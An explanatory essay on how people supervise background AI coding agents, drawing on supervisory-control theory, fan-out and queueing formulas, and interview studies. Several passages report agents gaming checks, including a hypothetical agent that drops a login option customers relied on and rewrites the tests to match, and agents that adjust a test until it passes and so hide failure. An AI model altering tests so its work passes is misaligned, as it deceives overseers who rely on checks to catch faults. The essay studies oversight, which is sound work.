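# Background AI agents and the people who supervise them

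## What changes when an agent works in the background

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can read and edit files, run commands and search for information, and it uses the outcome of each step to choose the next one. A background agent carries out a delegated task while nobody watches, then returns a result for a person to judge. In chat, by contrast, the person reads each reply before sending the next message. Many products now offer both. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, developers can work with an assistant live in their own editor, or assign a task to a "cloud agent" that runs on GitHub's infrastructure while they do something else.

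Background agents were first used for software. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues point out in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that OpenAI designed its agent Codex for programming, where people can check the output fairly easily. The usage records they analysed also include drafting documents, analysing spreadsheets and coordinating communication. OpenAI's own staff, who know the models well and have no usage limits, also use Codex for planning, recruiting and sales. Earlier research cited in the paper found people giving shopping and travel tasks to Perplexity's browser agent. Studies of supervision, though, still deal mostly with software developers.

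### One task in chat and in the background

Suppose a company's support staff use an internal web portal that lists customers' requests, or tickets, 25 to a page. They want a button to export tickets as a CSV (comma-separated values) file, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task like this to illustrate a dashboard for people who run several agents at once.

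A developer who does the job in chat types one sentence asking for an export button. The agent reads the ticket page's code and proposes a button next to the search box, but the developer asks for it in the existing menu instead. The agent writes the export, and the developer notices that the file holds only the 25 tickets on the screen, when the staff need every ticket that matches their search. When the agent asks to install a new library for writing CSV files, the developer refuses and names the module the team already uses for exports. The button works after perhaps twenty minutes. The developer made these three decisions as they came up, and none of them was in the opening sentence.

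To give the same job to a background agent, the developer has to write the decisions down first. Osmani (2026), a software engineer who runs many agents himself, lists what a usable brief contains in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*: the outcome, where the work belongs in the code, constraints, things not to do, acceptance criteria, off-limits files, and a way to verify the result. A sample task in his *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026) also includes stop conditions. If the agent cannot run a required check, it must halt and explain why, and it may not merge its own work.

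The agent then begins a session, which is one continuous run on one task with its own history and workspace. GitHub's cloud agent gets a temporary environment and works on a separate branch of the project, so its changes stay apart from the main version. It explores the code, edits it, and runs automated tests (programs that run the code and compare the results with the expected ones) and linters, which check the code's form. GitHub stops every session at 59 minutes. An agent may stop earlier to ask a question. A turn is the period from a start to the next stop, whatever the reason for the stop.

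The agent's work ends with a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that someone reviews before merging it. GitHub then adds the developer as a reviewer and notifies them. While the agent works, the developer can follow its session logs on GitHub or do something else, such as attend a meeting.

### What the person has to do differently

An agent that works in the background needs complete instructions at the start. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and compared their habits with Sheridan's model of supervisory control, which comes from research on autopilots and industrial robots. In Sheridan's model, the supervisor makes a plan and then "teaches" the machine by translating the plan into commands it can execute. With coding agents, these two steps merged because the developers wrote the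 plan in ordinary language and the agent worked directly from that text. Anything the plan left out was therefore missing from the agent's instructions.

Closing the gaps is hard because people don't notice which assumptions they have left unsaid. One of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent that follows the request literally codes a stop at T, but the software needs a setting for how long the stop lasts. Other interviewees found themselves over-explaining, down to naming the programming language. Some developers in the online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed have an agent interview them about the task before work begins, which brings out at least some of what they forgot to mention.

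Correction also comes later. In the chat version, the 25-ticket mistake took one message to correct. A background agent may build the export, its tests and its documentation on the same wrong assumption, and the developer finds out on opening the pull request. Sending the work back starts another run. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they then have to reread the whole change, since the agent may have altered other places while fixing the one they named. Osmani timed two features in a sample project. One took 7 minutes with no rejections, and the other took 56 minutes with two rejections and a human decision partway through. With only two features, and different ones, the times don't show how much a rejection adds, but they give a rough sense of the scale.

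When the result arrives, the developer has usually been busy with something else and must recall the task and work out what the agent did and why. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees compared reading an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting. Another spent a long time trying to understand the code to change something as small as a font size. Osmani approved a feature for marking favourites after its tests passed, came back a couple of days later to adjust it, and could not explain how it worked.

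While waiting for an agent, people are tempted to start more sessions, which compete for their attention. Of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed inside Microsoft Research, 8 most often ran three sessions at once. Developers discovered agents that had been waiting on an unanswered question. After working in a second window, one developer could neither remember nor find what they had asked for in the first. Osmani once typed a request for a dark colour scheme into the wrong project's session, and the agent there began work on it. Attention therefore limits fan-out, the number of sessions one person can keep working productively. Sessions can also conflict in the code. In Long and colleagues' illustration, the CSV export and a fix to the portal's page numbering change the same file, so the planning tool recommends doing one after the other.

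A run may also begin without a person starting it. GitHub's agent can run on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue (a written bug report or feature request). OpenHands' *How to Use Background Agents to Offload Coding Tasks Asynchronously* lists other triggers on the company's platform, including a label on a ticket, a mention in the chat service Slack, and a failed build. In the CSV case, someone on the support staff might write "I can't get my tickets into Excel", and that complaint would become the agent's brief. In *The Elastic Loop*, Glaser advises teams to specify beforehand what starts a run, what the agent may do, and when it has to ask.

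### Before, during and after

People can supervise an agent before it acts, while it works, or after it finishes. Dhanorkar and colleagues sorted their findings in this order, but they caution that the order partly reflects their questions, which covered each of these stages.

Before an agent acts, the person supervising it can answer a permission prompt or approve a plan. A permission prompt covers one step, such as running a command or installing a library. Plan approval covers the whole approach, so if the agent's plan for the CSV button is to "export the rows shown on the page", the developer can object before any code exists. Both keep a human in the loop, meaning that work cannot continue until a person approves. Osmani (2026) argues in *The Code Agent Orchestra* that fixing a bad plan takes far less effort than fixing bad code.

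Permission prompts suit background work poorly, because the agent sits idle until somebody answers. In Anthropic's agent Claude Code, manual mode stops for approval before most file edits, commands and network access, and plan mode is for exploring a project before changing it, according to Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of a person. Recent versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode unless someone has changed the setting. No mode approves certain actions by default, such as deleting critical directories. The classifier reviews actions for safety, so a person still has to read the plan or try the button to catch a harmless error, such as an export that covers the wrong tickets.

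During the run, the person can read the log, send a further message or stop the agent. A human is usually said to be "on the loop" when work continues by default and a person watches and may step in. Many people don't watch, however. Park and colleagues found that developers distinguished monitoring an agent from simply waiting for it, when they turned to another agent, other work or YouTube. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees rarely monitored in real time. The researchers suspect that these developers had made their tasks so small that runs ended quickly. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and that explanation fits long runs less well. One developer who tried redirecting an agent during a run found that it did not get back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

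After the run, the developer reviews the change. They read the diff, a list of the changed lines, and test the feature by setting a search filter, clicking export, opening the file and counting the rows. A reviewing model, a language model that assesses the work of another model or another copy of itself, may have already checked the change.

A single workflow can let a person supervise an agent before, during and after its work. GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent* describes a workflow in which the developer refines a plan until it matches their intent, can send messages to steer a research session, and inspects the diff before creating a pull request. Someone who starts the same agent from Slack or a ticket system gets a pull request directly, without the planning stage.

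### Three nested loops

A supervision loop is a cycle in which a person or a program checks work, corrects it and sends it on. The innermost loop runs between the agent and its automated checks (tests, fixed rules, classifiers and reviewing models). The agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher (2026) distinguishes this cycle from a program wrapped around the agent that keeps the task going after the model would otherwise have stopped. Both run without a person. Osmani describes an example of the second, in which a script runs the tests when an agent marks a task as complete and makes the agent keep working if any test fails.

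The middle loop runs between the person and the result. According to Park and colleagues, a developer who finds a fault in review either tells the agent what to change or makes the change by hand, then reviews again. Each new instruction restarts the inner loop, so a single remark such as "export all matching tickets" may lead to a dozen rounds of editing and testing before the developer sees anything.

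In the outer loop, the team revises the standing instructions that agents read at the start of every session, often kept in a file named AGENTS.md. If an agent writes its own CSV code instead of using the team's export module, telling it to use the module fixes that pull request. An instruction in AGENTS.md to use the module for every export should prevent the same mistake in later sessions, including those that colleagues start. Osmani describes a similar case from a demonstration, where a plan for a new feature left out a necessary change to the database structure. The plan was sent back for revision, and a rule about that step was added to AGENTS.md.

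The benefit of such files is less certain. Osmani cites research by Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich in which developer-written guidance improved agents' success rates by about 4%, while model-generated guidance lowered them by about 3% on average. Both effects are small, but they give teams some reason to write the files themselves.

Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, uses the outer loop to distinguish a person in the loop, who fixes the result, from a person on the loop, who changes the setup that produced it. A vendor's guide, *Background Agents and the Self-Driving Codebase*, applies "on the loop" to anyone who writes a prompt, walks away and reviews the output. Two teams that both claim to have humans on the loop may therefore be supervising their agents in different ways.

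### Reliability, intent and taste

A result can be good in one respect, such as reliability, and bad in another, such as intent or taste. A reliable result works as specified every time under the conditions it will meet, and leaves the rest of the system working. Intent is what the person who delegated the task wanted, including what they did not write down. Taste is a person's or team's standards of quality and style that no pass-or-fail test fully captures.

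An agent might build an export that includes every ticket matching the search, as the staff wanted, but mishandles commas. The subject "Printer broken, again" would split into two columns and shift everything to its right by one. The agent would have understood the intent, but the result would be unreliable. A test using a subject with a comma would expose the fault, and the agent could fix it in the inner loop without anyone's help.

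An agent might build an export that handles commas, quotation marks and accents perfectly but contains only the 25 tickets on the screen. The agent's tests compare the file with the page, and they all pass. The export is reliable by every available check, but it is useless to someone who needs last year's 4,000 tickets. Running the same tests again wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent based them on the same misreading of the request as the code.

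The export may also be correct and complete but still fail on taste. For example, the agent may have written 200 lines of its own CSV code when the team already had a module for it, added three settings nobody asked for, and labelled the button "Download as .csv file" when every other button in the portal has a one-word label. Park and colleagues found that developers complained of "lazy, sloppy, repetitive, and overly defensive code" from agents even with good safeguards in place. Morris distinguishes external quality, which users experience, from internal quality, which is how the code is built. He doubts that internal quality matters for its own sake, but says people should care about it when it affects external quality. He thinks it often does, because agents work faster and go wrong less often in well-structured code.

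Passing tests are weaker evidence than they look when the agent can edit the tests. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) contrasts agents with compilers because agents infer what an incomplete instruction meant and may modify their own tests. In Osmani's hypothetical example, a developer asks for GitHub as an additional login option, but the screen has room for only three. The agent drops one that customers were using and changes the tests to match, so every check passes.

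Which of the three standards a fault falls under depends on what people have written down. If the developer had specified "all tickets that match the current search, not only the visible page", the 25-row file would have violated the specification, and a test could have caught it as an ordinary reliability fault. The same can happen with matters of taste. Once the team adopts a rule that every export goes through the shared module, a linter can flag the duplicate code before a person sees it, but it would still miss the label on the button.

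## Theory of attention limits and error correction

The middle and outer loops depend on a person who has time to look at results and knows enough to judge them. Researchers studied both conditions in power stations, aircraft and mobile robots long before language models existed. Their work bears on how many background agents one person can run and how useful that person's checks are.

### Sheridan's supervisory control

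In 1983 nine specialists met to discuss how to study people who oversee automated machinery. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports the results. It uses "supervisory control" for everything a person does when working through a computer on a complex, partly automatic process. The term comes from a comparison with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary instead of the raw detail. The more intelligent the staff, the less the supervisor has to get involved.

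The simplest example in their report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to stop the doors from closing. In more elaborate systems, one person's computer directs many lower-level controllers, each running its own task. Sheridan and Hennessy call this "fanning out", and a developer with several sessions open works the same way.

The supervisor's work follows a cycle of five steps:

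- Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop.
- Instructing means turning that plan into commands.
- Monitoring means watching normal operation and making small adjustments.
- Intervening means breaking into the automatic operation to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
- Learning means drawing on the experience to plan better next time.

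In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) calls the second step "teach". He also lists discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This function is easy to overlook, and the developers who came back to find an agent stuck on an unanswered question had missed it.

Feedback runs through the cycle at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting alternate quickly, intervening leads back to instructing more slowly, and learning changes the plan only after a long delay. The three loops of background work match these speeds closely, except that automated checks now do most of the work in the fastest loop. Park and colleagues redrew the cycle with seven stages to fit what developers now do.

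Sheridan and Hennessy thought that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in such a system, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant facts even with access to them. A good system therefore supplies only what a particular decision requires, in a form the person can understand, and draws attention to failures. They also saw a drawback in layered systems. Each layer hides most of its activity from the others, which saves effort in normal operation but makes it hard to work out what happened when something goes wrong. An agent's summary of a pull request has the same drawback. It saves the developer some reading if the export works, but does little to help find the agent's mistake if it doesn't.

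How closely people check a system depends on how trustworthy it seems to them, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who trusts it too little spends time checking low-level functions and eventually prefers to do the job by hand. People can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite an experiment in which novices handed a task to an algorithm despite evidence in front of them that they could do it better and faster themselves.

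Sheridan's own paper distinguishes knowledge from calibration, which helps with misread requests. He measures the knowledge in a person's or computer's model of the world by how many possibilities it rules out. If a request has four equally likely readings, settling on one is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of knowledge, even if that reading is wrong. Calibration measures how well the model agrees with the truth or with another person's model. An agent that firmly assumes "export tickets" means the 25 tickets on the screen has plenty of knowledge in this sense but poor calibration. Sheridan points out that if a model gives a possibility zero probability, no amount of evidence can restore it. More testing by the same agent won't help if it never considered the right reading.

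### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how automation affects the operators who remain, with examples mainly from process plants and some from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers who think of operators as unreliable try to remove them by automating whatever they can. This leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers couldn't think how to automate, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. She argues that automation makes the hard parts of the job harder by removing the easy ones.

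One reason is that skills fade. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An expert who has spent months watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average.

Understanding also fades, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge argues that people develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She mentions a concern that automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Software teams may be in a similar position. A developer who has written CSV exports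 by hand will probably think to test a subject line with a comma in it, but it's less clear how someone who has only approved exports would learn to do that.

Besides general knowledge, an operator needs a sense of what the process is doing right now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once has minimal information to go on, and a developer who opens a pull request after an hour in a meeting has about as little.

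Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated plant was close to hopeless. Research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, she wrote, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." The computer is there because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether those decisions are right. At best, the operator can tell whether they look acceptable.

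She also cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's answers as well. Developers who reread a whole change after every correction may have a similar experience.

Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies to background agents. Her worst cases are processes that nobody can simply shut down, such as an aircraft in flight. Where stopping is simple and inexpensive, she recommends stopping automatically, and most coding sessions can wait overnight without harm. She also thought that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The person who delegates also knows what the task was for, an advantage her plant operators lacked. An agent can't work out from coding skill alone, for example, that the support staff need last year's tickets.

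The argument about lost understanding carries over much better, because reviewing code takes much the same knowledge as writing it. ufried's *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to white-collar work in general, where AI agents do the job and a person is supposed to watch and step in.

Her remedies all take time. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Since no simulator can contain faults that nobody has thought of, the training has to teach general strategies. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the largest investment in training.

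### How many sessions one person can run

Robotics researchers approached the supervisor's limits with a formula. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with the share of a person's time that a single robot uses up. Let the neglect time, NT, be how long the robot works acceptably while the person ignores it, and let the interaction time, IT, be how long the person must then spend on it. The robot's demand on attention is

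IT / (IT + NT).

A session that runs unattended for 20 minutes and then takes 4 minutes of someone's time demands 4/24, or one sixth, of that person's attention. Fan-out is the inverse of this demand:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1 = 20/4 + 1 = 6.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the "plus one" with a diagram of two bars. While one session runs for 20 minutes, the person can fit in five 4-minute contacts with other sessions, which makes six sessions including the original. This is an upper bound that holds only if the robots are identical and independent of one another, and two agents editing the same file are not independent.

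For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues test whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to all the others. Suppose a design session asks a question every 5 minutes, while two other sessions need 4 minutes of attention each. Those two take 8 minutes in total, so the design session will sometimes have to wait.

Neglect time ends when performance falls below a threshold that someone has to choose. A stricter threshold shortens neglect time and lowers fan-out. Apparent progress can also be misleading. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that is quickly getting closer to its target while heading into a dead end from which it will have to back out. Similarly, an agent that spends an hour exporting the wrong tickets looks busy throughout, but it stopped doing useful work when it misread the request.

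In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a variant of the formula that divides activity time (all the time a robot makes progress after a command) by interaction time. If an agent keeps working while the person deals with it, the activity time in the example is 24 minutes and the answer is still 6. If it stands idle during the contact, as agents usually do at the end of a turn, the answer is 5, because the session the person is attending to is no longer counted.

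In the main test, eight people raced for prize money, using 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. With robots that stopped at the first obstacle, players kept an average of 1.46 going. The average rose to 2.94 with robots that could bounce off obstacles and to 5.11 with robots that planned a route around them. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the planning robots reached 9.09. Fan-out therefore depended heavily on both the robots and the difficulty of the task. Similarly, a developer who comfortably runs six sessions of routine upgrades may manage only two on unfamiliar code.

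Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time directly, since most of it happens in the player's head, so they calculated it from the other two quantities. In the main test it was almost the same for all three kinds of robot, as it should be if the formula is right. In a later test, as the bouncing robots ran more slowly and each player could handle more of them, average fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44 and the calculated interaction time rose by nearly two fifths. Olsen and Wood attributed the increase to watching more robots and switching between them. The 4 minutes in the example would therefore tend to grow with the number of sessions.

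Each contact requires the person to notice which session needs help, recall what it was doing, work out what to do next, and express that as an instruction. Typing an instruction such as "export all matching tickets" takes a few seconds, but Olsen and Goodrich thought recalling the context was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

Faster agents can lower fan-out. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of their simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89 because the robots ran into obstacles sooner. In the example, agents that do the same work in 10 minutes rather than 20 cut fan-out from 6 to 3.5. The person can still handle at most 15 contacts of 4 minutes in an hour. Once someone is working at that limit, total output increases if agents get more done between contacts, but not if they just do the same work faster.

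In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou makes the same point from experience. He runs a company and has five to twenty agents working on a busy day, mostly on marketing, sales, personnel policy and data rather than code. On a good day he can manage about half a dozen. This matches the example only because of the numbers chosen for the example, but his account suggests that the limit isn't specific to programming. He finds that long mechanical jobs take almost none of his attention, while design and exploration take the most.

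### What happens when sessions queue

The formula assumes that sessions come back one after another, each just as the supervisor becomes free. In practice, three may finish together and then none for 15 minutes. Queueing theory has a standard model for this, originally about a mechanic who looks after several machines. Here, the supervisor deals with one session at a time while other sessions wait. The averages are still 20 minutes and 4 minutes, but both times vary at random with an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long.

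With N sessions and r = 4/20 = 0.2, the probability that no session needs the supervisor is

P₀ = 1 / Σ [N! / (N − k)!] rᵏ, summed over k from 0 to N.

For three sessions, the sum is 1 + 0.6 + 0.24 + 0.048 = 1.888, so P₀ is 0.53 and the supervisor is busy 47% of the time. At 15 contacts per fully busy hour, that is about 7 contacts an hour. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

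| Sessions | Supervisor busy | Contacts per hour | Average wait for attention | Sessions working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 7.1 | 1.5 min | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 9.0 | 2.6 min | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 12.1 | 5.7 min | 4.0 |
| 10 | 98% | 14.7 | 16.7 min | 4.9 |

These figures are illustrative and not based on measurements. Going from three sessions to six adds 5 contacts an hour, but going from six to ten adds fewer than 3 because the supervisor is already close to the ceiling of 15. With ten sessions, each one waits almost as long as it works. On average, no more than five sessions will be working at once, however many the supervisor opens.

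Drone researchers had already adjusted the formula for waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting time, WT, to the time spent on each contact:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With four sessions, the average wait is 2.6 minutes, and 20/(4 + 2.6) + 1 = 4.0. By this estimate, the person in the example can manage four sessions rather than six.

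Cummings and Mitchell count two kinds of waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. They studied operators who each supervised four simulated drones, and found that including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay occurred because operators didn't notice that a drone needed them. Capacity fell by 36% even in a highly automated version that should have relieved the queues. The table includes only queueing, so a person who overlooks notifications will do worse than its figures. A drone that waits may miss its target or crash, though, whereas an agent with a finished pull request only loses time.

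Studies of operator workload give another reason to stay below the maximum. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, five sessions take up 72% of the supervisor's time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators sharing a group of robots, and their results suggest that operators may be more effective below full capacity.

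The table's most important omission is the time it takes to switch between sessions. If recalling what a session was about adds 2 minutes to each contact, a supervisor with six sessions is busy 93% of the time and handles about 9 contacts an hour, rather than the 12 shown in the table. The model also leaves out the supervisor's other work, fatigue and any decline in attention over the day. Danjou, by contrast, describes running too many agents, forgetting what one of them was drafting and approving a sales email he hasn't properly read. He lets several agents finish and reviews their work in one pass, which makes each agent wait longer but reduces how often he has to switch.

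### What a second check adds

A contact is useful only if the person notices what is wrong. Suppose agents return 100 results, 20 of them faulty. If a check catches 60% of the faulty results and someone repairs those, 8 faulty results remain. A second check that also catches 60%, and whose misses are independent of the first's, leaves 40% of those 8, or 3.2 on average. If the second check misses the same faults as the first, all 8 remain.

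Most pairs of checks will fall somewhere between. If 5 of the 20 faults are misreadings of the request that every available check shares, like the export whose tests compare the file with the visible page, a check that catches 12 of the other 15 has an overall catch rate of 60%. A second check of the same strength leaves 5.6 faults, a third leaves about 5.1, and no further check of that kind will bring the number below 5. Someone who knows what the support staff wanted could find these 5 at once, even if that person is worse than the tests at finding ordinary bugs.

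The value of an additional check therefore depends on how many faults it catches that the existing checks missed, and a high overall catch rate is a poor guide to this. Experimenters have begun to measure how much checks overlap when models review each other's work. The overlap depends on where the checks get their information. A second reviewing model that reads the same brief as the first is unlikely to discover that the brief was incomplete.

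If a higher volume of results tires the reviewer, a larger share of the faults goes undetected. In the single-check example, suppose the number of results triples from 100 to 300 and the catch rate halves from 60% to 30%. Of the 60 faulty results, 42 then go undetected, more than five times the original 8. At the original catch rate, 24 would have gone undetected.

Checks also reject good work and introduce new faults. Suppose 20 of 100 results are faulty and a check catches 12 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in ten of the 80 sound results, it sends 8 back unnecessarily. If one in four repairs introduces another fault, the 12 repairs add 3, leaving 11 faulty results instead of 8. Some faults also matter more than others. A check that catches 60% of faults could find every misspelt label and miss every lost ticket.

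### What late correction costs

The timing of a check matters as well as its strength. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to build the export and makes a wrong assumption at step 5. If someone checks every 10 steps and recognises the mistake at the first check, the agent has wasted 5 steps, compared with 35 if the only check comes at the end.

Frequent checks also give the supervisor more chances to notice a wrong assumption. If each check has an independent 60% chance of catching it, then with checks at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40 the agent wastes about 11 steps on average. All four checks miss the assumption less than 3% of the time, compared with 40% for a single check at the end.

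But more frequent checks take more of the supervisor's attention. At 4 minutes each, four checks take 16 minutes and one takes 4. If a step lasts 2 minutes, checking every 10 steps leaves the agent unattended for 20 minutes at a time, as in the earlier example, and allows a fan-out of 6. Checking only at the end leaves it unattended for 80 minutes and allows a fan-out of 21. If only one run in ten contains such a mistake, the three extra checks per run take two hours of the supervisor's time over ten runs and save 30 steps, or one hour of the agent's time. On those figures, it would be cheaper to let the agents waste their time, which by Danjou's account costs cents.

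The comparison makes late checks look better than they are, though, because it counts only the agent's wasted steps. A person also has to read what the 40 steps produced, which will usually take longer than 4 minutes. Those steps can also hide the mistake. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller may compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but an agent that adjusts a test until it passes hides its failure.

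Teams can avoid much of this overhead by putting checks where mistakes are likely and easy to see. In the example, using two checks instead of four, one after step 10 and one at the end, would limit the wasted work to 5 steps. Approving the plan first could prevent even that waste if the plan states which tickets the file will contain. Frequent checks are more useful when steps have effects outside the workspace, because a developer cannot undo an agent's email to customers the way they can discard 35 steps of code.

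### Whether the loops improve or decay

Optimists about background agents expect the loops to correct errors faster than the agents make them. Automated checks remove many faults before anyone looks, reviewers remove more, and the lessons go into the standing instructions. Some of the developers whose discussions Park and colleagues analysed turned guidance they kept repeating into reusable assets. On this view, each fault needs attention only once, agents run unattended for longer as the instructions improve, and a person can run more sessions without loss of quality.

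Pessimists doubt that the checks will stay as effective over time. Agents, their tests and the models that review them may miss the same errors, in which case an added check catches a smaller share of the remaining errors than it would catch on its own. People who approve dozens of good results start to read less carefully. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they also gradually lose the understanding they need to judge it.

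These problems can compound. Someone who runs more sessions has less time for each result, learns less about the code from it, and so takes longer to judge the next one or judges it less well. The optimists' remedy of writing standing instructions is vulnerable to the same decline, because a team can only write a rule about a fault that someone has noticed. If reviewers catch fewer faults, the instructions stop improving, and the team may mistake this for success because it sends the agents fewer complaints.

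The two sides also disagree about what a good handover looks like. Danjou wants each agent to explain what it changed and why, so that he can judge the result in ten seconds. That would shorten every contact and raise fan-out. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have had to think about its meaning, and she speculated that operators might learn little from a display that required no thought. If she was right, summaries that save reviewers' attention now will leave them with less of the understanding they need later.

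Several measurements would help settle the dispute, most directly the catch rate as the number of results per reviewer rises. In the example with 300 results, the reviewer would have to catch 87% of the faults to let no more than the original 8 through. If the catch rate instead drops to 30%, standing instructions would have to prevent four out of five faults, reducing the share of faulty results from 20% to below 4%. The gain from developer-written guidance that Osmani cites is far smaller, although the research behind it doesn't show how much a team could gain by adding rules for years.

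The value of automated checks depends on what proportion of the errors missed by earlier checks they catch. This should be measured separately for ordinary bugs and misunderstandings of the request, since the optimists may well be right only about the bugs. Teams could also count how often a fault returns after someone has written a rule against it, how many new faults each repair introduces, and how many steps pass between a mistake and its discovery. Measuring the time per contact with two sessions open and again with eight would show how much of the theoretical fan-out is lost to switching.

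Understanding is harder to measure because it fades slowly. Researchers could test it by asking supervisors, after some months of delegating, to explain a part of the system that agents wrote or to find a planted fault without an agent's help, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who still write that kind of code themselves. Records of merged pull requests can't replace this test, because a developer who no longer understands the code can keep approving changes at the same rate, and the records will look the same as long as the agents' work is good.

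## Interviews and surveys of people who supervise agents

If the theory is right, people running several agents will overlook some, forget what others were doing, and check results less carefully as the number of agents grows. Researchers have started asking developers and other workers whether this matches their experience. Dhanorkar and colleagues write that most research on human oversight of AI consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to explore what people do in real settings.

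People who supervise agents can describe their habits and how tiring they find the work, but they can't reliably report their own error rates, because a reviewer who misses a fault usually doesn't know it. A developer who credits a good run to a careful plan also can't know how the run would have gone without one.

### Nineteen workflow diagrams

Park and colleagues recruited 19 people who already used coding agents regularly and had at least three years of professional software development or comparable research experience. Each brought a task of about 40 minutes from their own project, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system or adding sound effects to a game. They worked with their usual agents over a video call and thought aloud. Afterwards they drew a diagram of how they supervise, dividing the work into the stages they saw as distinct and marking where they went back.

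The researchers built a first version of their framework from eight sessions. They then compared it with each of the other 11 sessions, dropping one stage and adding one loop. The final version has seven stages.

| Stage | What the developer does | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and success criteria | Monitor or wait |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes during the run | Wait or review, or a new plan if something is fundamentally wrong |
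| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor or review |
| Review | Reads the changes, runs tests and tries the feature | Teach, manual fix, update assets or a new task |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct, or what the plan left out | Monitor or wait, then review |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand | Review |
| Update assets | Writes lessons into files that guide later sessions | The next plan |

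Three of the stages also repeat individually. Developers went over a plan several times before handing it to the agent, often with an AI proposing or criticising changes. While monitoring, they might send the agent another prompt without stopping it and keep reading. They rarely finished a review in one pass. One participant first counted how many acceptance tests had passed, then clicked around the feature at random.

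Developers alternate between monitoring and waiting within a single run. One would read for a while, leave, and stop the agent if something seemed badly wrong when they returned. Another used the wait to plan the next task and hand it to another session, which is how fan-out arises in practice.

One developer said that most of the teaching after a review made up for something they had failed to communicate. Another said that a plan cannot include everything they intend, so the agent guesses the rest, and the developer sees the guesses only in review. Developers made changes by hand when that was quicker than explaining them.

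Updating assets is optional. In the learning stage of Sheridan's model, the supervisor's own understanding improves, but in the new framework the lesson goes into a file. This helps the next agent but may not help the developer, which matters if Bainbridge was right that people keep their knowledge only by using it.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have influenced the diagrams. Before asking participants to draw, they explained Sheridan's stages, although they said the drawings didn't have to follow them. A 40-minute task also reveals little about runs that last for hours, so the researchers had to rely on what participants remembered of their other work. Although the researchers call the participants experienced, 11 of the 19 had five years of experience or less.

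### Developers' advice on Reddit

To look beyond these 19 people, Park and colleagues collected 41,757 posts from three Reddit forums, dated 17 May to 17 August 2026. Two of the forums are about the agents Claude Code and Codex, and the third is for developers with at least three years of experience. A language model picked out passages about supervision, and the researchers then read the 102 relevant threads with the most such passages, which had 12,912 comments in total. Only 6 of these threads came from the forum for experienced developers. This way of choosing threads favours people who enjoy describing their set-ups at length, and nobody checked whether the set-ups work as well as their owners claim.

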